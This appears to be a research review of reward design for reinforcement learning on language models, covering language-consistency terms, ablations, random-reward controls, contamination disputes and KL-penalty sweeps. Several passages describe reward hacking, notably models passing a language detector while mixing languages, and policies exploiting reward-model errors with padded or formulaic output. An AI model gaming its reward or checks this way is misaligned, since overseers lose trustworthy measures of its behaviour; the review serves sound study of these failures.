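Developers combine the language term with correctness in several ways, which determine whether a model can get more reward by switching to English. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a model called M-Thinker with a strict gate that gives a response −1 if a language detector finds the wrong language, or more than one language, in the reasoning or the answer. *LANG* (2026) gives 1 if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) add bonuses for format and language, each worth half the correctness reward, but only to correct answers. If the response is in the question's language, Ki and colleagues multiply the correctness reward by a factor that grows from 1.2 to 3 during training.

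The table applies these formulas to a Japanese problem, assuming valid formatting. The last column gives the accuracy at which reasoning in Japanese would earn the same average reward as reasoning in English, assuming the model solves the problem 60% of the time that way.

| Reward | Correct, in English | Correct, in Japanese | Wrong, in Japanese | Japanese accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
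| *Magistral* | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 49% |
| Dobler and colleagues | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 45% |
| Ki and colleagues, start of training | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 50% |
| Ki and colleagues, end of training | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 20% |
| *LANG* | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | above 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | −1 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0 | 0% |

With Magistral's weights, answering in English earns more reward on average whenever it is more than 11 percentage points more accurate than answering in the question's language. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward with the same proportions, 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for language, on two distilled DeepSeek models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never answered in any of the five training languages. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed in the question's language at least 90% of the time for French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai, but never for Korean.

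The 11-point threshold explains some of this. In the 7B model, the accuracy gap between training without a language term and training with the strict gate was 12.9 points in Korean, 5.2 in French and 2.4 in Portuguese. But in the 1.5B model the bonus also failed in French and Portuguese, with gaps of 10.8 and 6.6 points. Before reinforcement learning, that model solved 24% of the French problems and 46% of the English ones, so switching to English may have earned it more reward early on, before its French could improve.

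Training can't reinforce a language that the model never samples, so Dobler and colleagues rewarded a language only if it appeared in at least 2.5% of the starting model's responses. For several of their models, Chinese was the only language other than English to meet this threshold.

### Removing two terms from M-Thinker

M-Thinker's reward has a further term, which Zhang and colleagues call cross-lingual thinking alignment. A judge model compares the response's reasoning with a correct English solution to the same problem, written by the model itself, and scores the overlap between 0 and 1. The reward for a correct answer is 1 plus this score. Zhang and colleagues removed the language and alignment terms separately and together, and so tested all four combinations. These are the 1.5B model's results on MMATH, averaged over the five training languages:

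| Reward | In the question's language | Accuracy | Correct and in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Without alignment | 99.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Without language | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.0% |
| Without both | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Without the language term, the model stopped using the question's language in all five cases and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Zhang and colleagues write that the model answered every question in English, but their figures for the ten tested languages suggest that it answered many Chinese questions in Chinese.

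They also write that the model without either term performed worst, which is true only of the combined score in the last column, averaged over all ten languages (8.1%, against 9.3% when only the language term was removed). That model's accuracy was almost the highest of the four. The combined score counts a correct English answer to a Japanese question as a failure, so removing the language term was bound to lower it.

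The alignment term raised accuracy by 3.9 points with the language term but only 0.2 points without it. When a model already reasons in English, its reasoning presumably resembles the English solution without an extra reward.

### Getting past the detector

M-Thinker's near-perfect consistency score comes from the same detector that scored its outputs during training. When Wang and colleagues trained their own models on M-Thinker's reward, the reasoning often contained many Chinese and English words. In one example, the detector classified the reasoning for a Thai mathematics question as Thai with a confidence above 99.99%, although the text switched repeatedly between Thai, Chinese and English.

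Wang and colleagues attribute this unreadable mixture to the combination of the two terms. The alignment term rewards reasoning that resembles an English solution, which is easiest to write in English, while the language term rewards text that the detector accepts. A response with enough Thai words to pass can earn both rewards. Zhang and colleagues' model reasoned in English when trained with an alignment term and no language term, and Wang and colleagues' models mostly kept to the question's language when trained with a language bonus and no alignment term. The mixture appeared when both terms were present, so it can't be attributed to either term alone.

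The evidence for this interaction isn't conclusive, because the runs that Wang and colleagues compared also scored language differently. One gave a 0.1 bonus and the other applied M-Thinker's −1 penalty, and the heavier penalty might encourage a model to fool the detector even without the alignment term. Zhang and colleagues did train with the penalty alone, but they measured the result with the same kind of detector, which would miss the mixing. In their results on five languages outside the training set, consistency was 92.4% without the alignment term and 84.5% with it, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

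The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the rewards. Wang and colleagues counted responses that were correct and had at least a given share of their steps in the question's language. With the share set at 80%, M-Thinker's reward scored 38.2% and the plain bonus scored 31.6%. At 95%, the plain bonus scored higher, with 27.2% against 22.9%.

Ki and colleagues tested the published M-Thinker models with a score that combines line-by-line and word-by-word checks. The two versions scored 0.3% and 0.1% in the training languages, compared with more than 99% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and the new score is close to zero if either check almost always fails. The new score also gave the untrained model 51.9%, compared with 6.0% on Zhang and colleagues' measure. But both outside tests suggest that M-Thinker's training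 reduced complete switches to English while leaving a lot of language mixing within responses.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Progressive Code-Switching, checks the language of each line of reasoning. A model could get past this check too, by putting English in one very long line, and the longest lines did grow in four of the five languages. The researchers then had a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, check those lines for mixed languages, which is a stronger test than reusing the training detector. It found mixing in 0.7% to 1.6% of cases.

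### A translation model that needed the term

Removing the language term tends to raise accuracy in mathematics but can lower it in translation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. One reward term used an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, to score how close the translation's meaning was to a reference translation. The other used a simple rule to check for mixed scripts. Some runs added BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference.

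| Reward terms | Similarity of meaning to the reference |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.559 |
| Meaning and language | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language | 0.638 |
| BLEU, meaning and language | 0.618 |
| BLEU and meaning | 0.231 |

Removing the language term from the three-term reward lowered similarity from 0.618 to 0.231, far below the starting model's score. The paper reports that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without the term, and concludes that rewarding meaning alone isn't enough. The table doesn't fully support that conclusion because it has no run with the meaning term alone.

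The paper's explanation is that a multilingual embedding model may give high scores to mixed-language text, and that the policy learns to exploit this. This is hard to reconcile with the result, because the similarity score collapsed in the failed run even though it was part of the reward. Training may instead have broken down. The meaning term gives no reward below a threshold set at about the starting model's quality, so once mixing had pushed translations below that threshold, the term could no longer push them back up.

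### What consistency costs

Dobler and colleagues ran the broadest test of how much accuracy models lose by reasoning in the user's language. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in up to eleven languages, and compared a reward for reasoning in the question's language with an equal reward for reasoning in English. Swapping one reward for the other keeps the number of terms and their weights the same, which avoids much of the rescaling that removing a term causes under GRPO. On the languages used in training, English reasoning was more accurate by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

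These averages probably understate how much performance drops when a model reasons in another language instead of English, because they cover only the models and languages for which both rewards succeeded in controlling the reasoning language. They leave out cases where the starting model almost never used the language, and the drop might be largest in those cases. The experiment also had no run without a language reward, so it compares other languages with English but can't show the effect of adding either reward.

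The same experiment shows that a model may learn a different rule from a reward term than the designer intended. Models trained on questions in a single language, and rewarded for answering in the question's language, used the training language in 51.0% of responses to questions in new languages and the question's language in 35.0%. If every training question is in Bengali, "match the question" and "always use Bengali" earn the same reward. Models trained on eleven languages consistently matched the question, even in languages they hadn't trained on.

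Researchers disagree about whether mixing languages helps a model reason. Dobler and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that English or mixed-language reasoning is often more accurate than reasoning in the user's language, while Ki and colleagues treat switching in the middle of a response as a failure. Most of the large accuracy gains above came from models that switched to English completely, so they reflect the advantage of the model's strongest language rather than the effect of mixing. DeepSeek's ablation comes closer to testing mixing, since its model mixed languages during training. It found no clear benefit in mathematics and a slight one in coding. However, a model allowed to mix languages can also use more English, so the ablation doesn't fully separate the two effects.

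Two experiments suggest that some variation in language is useful during training. Wang and colleagues at first rewarded responses if at least 10% of their steps were in the question's language, and raised the requirement to 95% as the model improved. When they instead rewarded the model in proportion to the share of such steps from the beginning, it switched to the question's language faster but was less accurate throughout training. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that polyGRPO, a version of GRPO, raised a 7B model's average accuracy on a mathematics test in eleven languages from 73.0% to 75.9%, and that smaller models gained 3.0 and 3.8 points. Variation in language may help a model explore different solutions, even if the finished model should keep to one language.

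If mixing languages itself helped reasoning, a consistency term would lower accuracy even in English. If it lowers accuracy only because the model is weaker in other languages, the loss should shrink as the model improves in them. Progressive Code-Switching supports the second account, since it lost only 1.8 points on MMATH compared with correctness-only training on Qwen3-8B-Base, while the plain bonus lost 8.2. Its fine-tuning data also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The plain bonus also lowered accuracy on English questions, from 46.1% to 39.8%. Banning mixed reasoning could explain this drop, but the model trained without the bonus had reasoned mostly outside the five target languages during training, so it probably had far more practice in English.

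## Experiments that train on one term alone or on a meaningless reward

Training on one reward term alone can show that the term is sufficient for a trait, but the size of its effect depends on the baseline. Researchers usually compare the trained model with the model before training, which attributes every change to the term, including changes that the same algorithm would have caused with any reward. They can measure those changes by training on a reward that carries no information, such as a coin flip for every rollout. Suppose 20% of responses have a trait before training, 60% after training on the term, and 55% after training on coin flips. The term then explains 5 of the 40 points. If training on coin flips also produces 60%, the term explains none of the increase.

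### Length as the only reward

Models trained on human preferences usually write longer answers than before. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the improvement a reward for length alone could reproduce. They used three sets of preference data: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). For each, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using PPO with a KL penalty, first on a learned reward model and then on

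R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

where L is a target length of 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. The reward peaks at the target and falls on either side of it. A panel of OpenAI models then compared 500 answers from each trained model with answers from the starting model.

| Training | Wins, WebGPT | Tokens | Wins, Stack | Tokens | Wins, RLCD | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 100 | 50% | 203 | 50% | 59 |
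| Learned reward model | 58% | 230 | 58% | 257 | 63% | 94 |
| Length reward | 56% | 118 | 59% | 252 | 64% | 98 |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 167 | 58% | 248 | 51% | 163 |
| None, longest of eight answers | 48% | 141 | 57% | 249 | 52% | 117 |

The length reward came within two points of the learned reward model on every dataset, but it needed the KL penalty. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew much longer and their win rates fell back almost to 50%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to fill the extra length with description. The last row supports this, because picking the longest of eight untrained answers gave longer text on RLCD than length training did but hardly raised the win rate. These runs therefore show that a length term and a KL penalty are sufficient together.

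The length reward also reproduced the learned reward model's wins on WebGPT, but it led to answers about half as long, probably because the formula gives no extra reward for length beyond the target.

Singhal and colleagues tested in two further ways whether length was responsible for the gains from the learned reward models. First, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the learned reward had risen within each band. The rise within bands was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Second, they rebalanced the preference data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, and fitted new reward models. On Stack, the policy trained with the rebalanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and these beat answers from the policy trained with the original reward model in 57% of comparisons. So length was sufficient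 for the gain on Stack but not necessary. On RLCD, the rebalanced reward model still correlated strongly with length, and the policy trained with it lost to the policy trained with the original.

### Longer training reverses the result

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, came to the opposite conclusion about length. They used simple formulas as proxies for a strong 34-billion-parameter reward model, which gave the gold score. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO for up to 5,000 steps and computed the proxy and gold scores on 805 prompts every 500 steps. A formula succeeded if the gold score rose along with the proxy score.

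The formulas multiply three terms:

- length, the number of words divided by 100, with no upper limit;
- repetition, the share of three-word sequences in the response that are unique;
- relevance, the similarity between the prompt and the response according to an embedding model.

A fourth version sorts prompts by type. For questions with a definite answer, it replaces length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. The table shows the results after training on Anthropic's public preference data. The second column is the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores during training, where 1 means they always rose together.

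| Reward | Rank correlation | Tokens | Repetition | Sentences on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% |
| The same, sorted by prompt type | 0.99 | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% |
| Gold reward model | | 220 | 0.08 | 85.3% |

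Training on length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it, although the proxy score kept rising. Relevance alone also failed, and Kim and Seo describe a similar pattern without giving figures. The product of all three terms succeeded. Judged by single-term runs, neither length nor relevance would deserve any credit for the final gold score. Yet removing relevance from the three-term product lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.05, the kind of interaction that multiplied terms tend to produce. (Multiplication wasn't essential. Adding the terms of the fourth version gave a win rate one point lower, with longer answers.)

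Kim and Seo attribute the conflict with Singhal and colleagues' earlier study to its shorter training. Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps and never for more than 400, so their runs would have ended while the gold score was still rising. The step counts exaggerate the difference, since Singhal and colleagues used 64 responses per step and Kim and Seo's settings imply between 8 and 32. Singhal and colleagues' usual runs ended after about 10,000 to 13,000 responses, and Kim and Seo's gold score peaked somewhere between 8,000 and 48,000. Shorter training is therefore still a plausible explanation, but a less certain one.

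The two length rewards also differ. Training towards a target length gives no incentive to go far past it, whereas a reward of 0.01 for every word keeps growing without limit. This unlimited growth probably explains why Kim and Seo's length-only model wrote 351 tokens with heavy repetition. No experiment has varied the duration of training and the form of the length reward separately.

Whether training on length alone appears to help also depends on the measure. When GPT-4 compared answers to only 80 questions, Kim and Seo's length-only model scored 67.5% against its own starting model, which agrees with Singhal and colleagues' result. But the same model did badly on the gold score. In separate runs on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, training on length alone cut the score on SuperNI, a test of following instructions on unfamiliar tasks, from 34.9 to 7.4.

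### Credit depends on the order of adding terms

Kim and Seo's table follows a common design that starts with one term and adds the others one by one. This takes only n training runs for n terms. But each step measures a term's effect given the terms already present, so adding the terms in a different order can change how much credit each one gets.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* contains enough runs to try both orders. Its reward has one term for the right basic elements and one for the right structure. On a test in which Llama-3.1-8B translates commands into longer action sequences than it saw in training, the starting model got 11.88% exactly right. Training on the element term gave 20.97%, on the structure term 22.13%, and on both 23.44%. The second test, CFQ, turns questions into database queries, and the model went from 77.42%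 to 83.44%. Subtracting the scores gives the credit for each order, in percentage points:

| Order of adding | Element term, action sequences | Structure term, action sequences | Element term, CFQ | Structure term, CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element term first | 9.09 | 2.47 | 4.18 | 1.84 |
| Structure term first | 1.31 | 10.25 | 0.71 | 5.31 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.20 | 6.36 | 2.45 | 3.58 |

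On action sequences, whichever term comes first receives at least 79% of the total gain. A paper that reported only one order could therefore make either term look like the important one. The last term can also receive the larger share if the terms reinforce each other, as the coverage and direction terms did in Salimi and colleagues' experiment.

Part of the first term's large share may not be specific to that term. With ten attempts per problem, the starting model solved 23.77% of the action-sequence problems and the model trained on both terms solved 24.39%. With one attempt, they solved 11.02% and 23.85%. Training therefore mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Different rewards might all have some of this effect, which is attributed to whichever term is added first.

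Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, added reward terms in only one order. Their models write a short analysis of a maths problem, called a preplan, then a plan, and then the solution. The reward always includes terms for the outcome and the format. They first added a penalty for preplans that give away the solution, then a reward for plans that follow the preplan. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 93.4% to 95.6% and then to 96.6%. Training on the full reward raised it to 97.2%. They conclude that the terms complement each other.

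The last increase is hard to attribute to any one term, because the row before it should already contain all four. If that row left out the penalty, the four rows would cover every combination of the two added terms, but Wang and Zhang describe the rows as cumulative. The table also starts from a weak model. Trained on only the outcome and format terms, it scored 2.6 points below the untrained model, which reached 96.0%, and 3.2 below a model trained with plain GRPO on correctness. Most of the 3.8-point rise across the table therefore makes up for that deficit. The full reward scored 0.6 points above plain GRPO, a difference of three problems.

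### Random, incorrect and format-only rewards

None of these experiments shows how the model would have changed under a reward that carries no information about its answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for mathematics in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards that had little or no connection with correctness. One was random, one depended only on the format of the response, and one rewarded answers that matched incorrect labels. They also tried labels chosen by majority vote and training on a single example. The table shows the gains they reported on MATH-500 and how each compares with the gain from the random reward.

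| Reward | Gain over starting model | Difference from random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 29.1 | +7.7 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | +5.7 |
| Single training example | 26.0 | +4.6 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 | +2.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 0 |
| Format only | 13.8 | −7.6 |

By the usual comparison, the format reward raises accuracy by 13.8 points, but a random reward raises it by more. The correctness reward raises accuracy by 29.1 points, of which only 7.7, or about a quarter, remain after subtracting the random reward's gain. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore didn't require the information in the correct labels, though the random and correct rewards may raise accuracy in different ways.

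This result is surprising given the update formula. Group normalisation makes the advantages from coin-flip rewards as large as those from real rewards, but their sign doesn't depend on the response. Each update is as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it, so the average update should be zero.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which breaks this balance. Suppose the algorithm stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise only to 1, an increase of 11%, so the limit never stops an upward push. A downward push stops at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, both limits (0.12 and 0.08) are within reach. Random pushes therefore tend to favour tokens that the model already writes often. (This happens only if the optimiser takes several steps on the same rollouts, because the probabilities haven't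 changed at the first step.)

Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned in program code before reinforcement learning, and according to Shao and colleagues, the bias amplified this habit even when the reward was uninformative. The random-reward run shows that code reasoning can spread without a correctness term, so a researcher who saw it spread during training on correct answers could easily credit that term by mistake.

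The gains from uninformative rewards mostly failed to carry over to other model families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The effect of an uninformative reward depends on the model, so its result on one model can't serve as the control for another.

### The dispute over contamination

Much of the later argument is about whether Qwen2.5-Math was trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.60% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.80%. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. The random-reward gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math's release, though its problems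 are also harder.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen2.5-Math's developers acknowledge possible contamination in their report, because the training and validation sets of the MATH data closely resemble each other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism: training on a spurious reward shifts the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, the correctness term's share of the gain depends on the test. It is about a quarter on MATH-500 and perhaps nearly all on problems the model hasn't seen.

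Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores. They compared the figures in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official releases and standardised evaluations. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. If the reported starting score is too low, all six gains in the table are too large by the same amount. The 7.7-point gap between the correct and random rewards would not change, which is another reason to prefer that comparison.

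Researchers also disagree about clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its choices. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one rival explanation is that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and the gains come from the strength of the model. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce by accident.

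Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the best evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They found gains from random rewards even on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which no model could have memorised. They used OLMo-2 checkpoints saved at successive points during its original training. Early checkpoints barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly with random ones. Large gains from random rewards appeared only in mid-training, when the developers add curated, task-focused text.

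The most controlled experiment used one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from early mid-training. Both learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 repeated runs of 500 updates.

| Source of rollouts | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
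| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more from either set of rollouts, so the difference must come from the model. Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean the performance that further training can attain from a given starting point. They also criticise the model-strength explanation, because both models received the same responses and accidental rewards.

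The best runs gained far more than is typical. In the second row, one run rose by 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain. The other fifteen improved by about 0.4 points on average. The evidence in the last row is stronger because the fifteen runs other than the best one still gained 11.7 points on average.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised a later checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem, so the instruction presumably led the model to produce the kind of response that solving one requires, and some random updates made that kind of response more reliable.

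*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. More than one account could be right, since contamination could explain much of the gain on MATH-500 while something else explains the gain on new problems.

### The control run

Whichever account is right, an experiment that credits a reward term with a trait needs a comparison run with the same algorithm, starting model and prompts but an uninformative reward. Under GRPO, that reward has to vary within each group, because a constant reward trains nothing and so can't show the algorithm's effects.

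Shuffling real scores is a convenient way to build a meaningless reward. The training code scores the responses as usual, then randomly reassigns the scores within each group of responses to the same prompt. Each group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, so GRPO computes the same set of advantages but assigns them to responses at random. A coin-flip reward would also keep the algorithm unchanged, but it could change how often scores vary within a group, because real correctness scores are all the same when a prompt is so easy or so hard that every response succeeds or fails.

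A meaningless reward has the same average for every policy, so if the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy. Any lasting change in the trait then comes from the algorithm or from chance. Chance can have a large effect, as the run that reached 80% shows, so the control needs several random seeds, and the comparison should use the average or median of those runs. Comparing one run on a real term with the best of many random-reward runs would hide a real effect, and comparing it with a single random-reward run could suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

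Researchers can also randomise one part of a reward and leave the rest intact. Kim and Seo did this in their AlpacaFarm runs, where they sorted prompts by type. The score on SuperNI was 22.6 without sorting, 28.4 with types assigned at random, and 34.9 with types assigned by GPT-4. So 5.8 of the 12.3 points gained didn't depend on sorting the prompts correctly. They probably came from giving some prompts a reference answer and no incentive for length. Without the random assignment, all 12.3 points would have seemed to come from correct sorting.

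The control matters most for traits that the starting model already shows often, because clipping can amplify those. Wang and colleagues trained a model on multilingual mathematics with only a correctness reward and no such control, and it almost entirely stopped reasoning in the question's language. A bias towards the model's existing habits would probably have worked against that change, so the correctness reward is the likelier cause. The evidence that the reward caused the change is weaker when long responses or reasoning in code were already common before training and became more common during it. A shuffled-reward run would show how much of that increase the algorithm produces by itself.

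## Experiments that vary the weight of KL and length penalties

Varying a term's weight can overturn the conclusion drawn from removing it, because a trait may not change until the weight reaches a threshold, or may change in one direction and then reverse.

Rare responses with very high scores can cause a reversal, as when responses without a trait all score 1, while nine in ten with it score 0 and the tenth scores 5. If half of the starting model's responses have the trait, the formula for the best policy gives these rates at different strengths of the KL penalty:

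| β | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the trait | 49.1% | 49.0% | 50.6% | 56.2% | 85.3% | 100% |

Removing the penalty from a run at β = 2 raises the trait's frequency from 56.2% to 100%, which suggests that the penalty suppresses it. But these two runs alone don't show that training on the same reward at any β above about 3.3 makes the trait slightly rarer than it was in the starting model, or that most of the change happens below β = 2.

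### Steering by distance

OpenAI's first experiments with training language models on human preferences already used a KL penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked human labelers to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty, the only term in the reward that favoured coherence, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They write that training on the style score without the penalty would produce incoherent text.

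A fixed β turned out to be a poor control. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let the code adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the policy has drifted too far, the KL weight β rises by up to 2% at a time, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The sweep therefore varies the target divergence, and β is a result of each run. In one sweep on a small model, with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the samples less natural.

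Such a controller can hide the effect of removing another reward term, but it helps when studying the KL penalty itself because runs with different seeds end at about the same distance. Later practice moved away from it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training library TRL has since deleted its version, and the open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, for a model that summarises Reddit posts. Human labelers compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. As the penalty weakened, the labelers at first liked the summaries more, and then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

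Stiennon and colleagues print some summaries from an over-optimised policy that they label "KL 250". Three of them, about gymnastics, a work computer and old scars, all contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea in the same crude words. They describe the summaries as long and low in quality, though they still convey the gist of the posts. If 250 is the divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a summary has at most 48 tokens, each token was on average over 180 times as likely under this policy as under the starting model.

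In the sweep, a strong penalty prevents these habits, but that doesn't mean a weak penalty causes them. Nothing in the KL penalty favours a triple question mark, so the habits must come from errors in the reward model. The penalty determines how far training can exploit those errors.

### The same distance with and without a penalty

A penalty might help by keeping the policy close to its starting point, or by leading it to better responses at the same distance from that point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) separated these two effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold score and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised policies against the proxies with PPO.

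Without a KL penalty, the gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises, peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero, the starting model's score, at log d = a/b. The second distance is e times the first, so by this formula the gains vanish at a KL divergence about 7.4 times that of the peak. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

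Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, which had the same effect on that score as stopping training early. At any given distance, though, the penalty raised the proxy score and so widened the gap between the two.

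The higher proxy score is expected in theory, because the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. This does not guarantee a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the starting model. In their runs this indirect limit led to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

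Their design suggests a better way to test the KL penalty. After the same number of steps, runs with and without the penalty will usually be at different distances from the starting model. Plotting the trait against KL divergence for each β accounts for this difference. If the curves coincide, the penalty only affected how far the policy moved, and if they differ, it also affected which responses the policy learned. Either could explain why Singhal and colleagues' length reward worked only with a KL penalty.

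The relationship between the gold score and distance from the starting model can depend on the training method. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with newer models and several values of β. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only near the starting model. Their method, which penalises tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support, moved the model further without the gold score falling.

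They attribute the difference to where the proxy makes mistakes. On responses with only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.91% of comparisons. On responses with at least one unsupported token, it agreed in 58.10%, not much better than chance. The KL penalty penalizes any move away from the starting model equally, even where the proxy is reliable, so a β strong enough to prevent errors may also prevent improvements.

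### When no value of β is enough

In these experiments some value of β gave a good result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this needn't be so if the reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly so. (Formally, the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.)

The proof builds a policy that almost always copies the starting model but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that the starting model's response scores above t is either 1/t² (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (not a heavy tail). For each case, the table shows the KL divergence of a policy that gives these high-scoring responses often enough to raise the average reward by at least 10.

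| Score t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets this extra reward with almost no divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. Its other responses are unchanged, so its real quality hardly improves. The sum Z(x) in the formula for the best policy is also infinite at every β, so the formula gives no best policy and can't predict the result of a sweep.

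The paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true quality of the best policy instead grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The proof assumes that true quality has no upper bound, and the paper notes that independence probably fails in practice.

To find out which case is realistic, the researchers examined the scores that two public reward models gave to text, including 30,000 random token sequences. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. The problem could arise from a learned reward model whose scores have no upper limit, but not from format and correctness scores, which are bounded.

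### GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models train mostly on checked answers, where errors in the reward are less of a worry, and many have dropped the KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how long to reason, sets β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0 throughout. It argues that the model has to discover behaviours that its starting point rarely produces, such as answering at once, and that a penalty for moving away from that starting point would hinder this.

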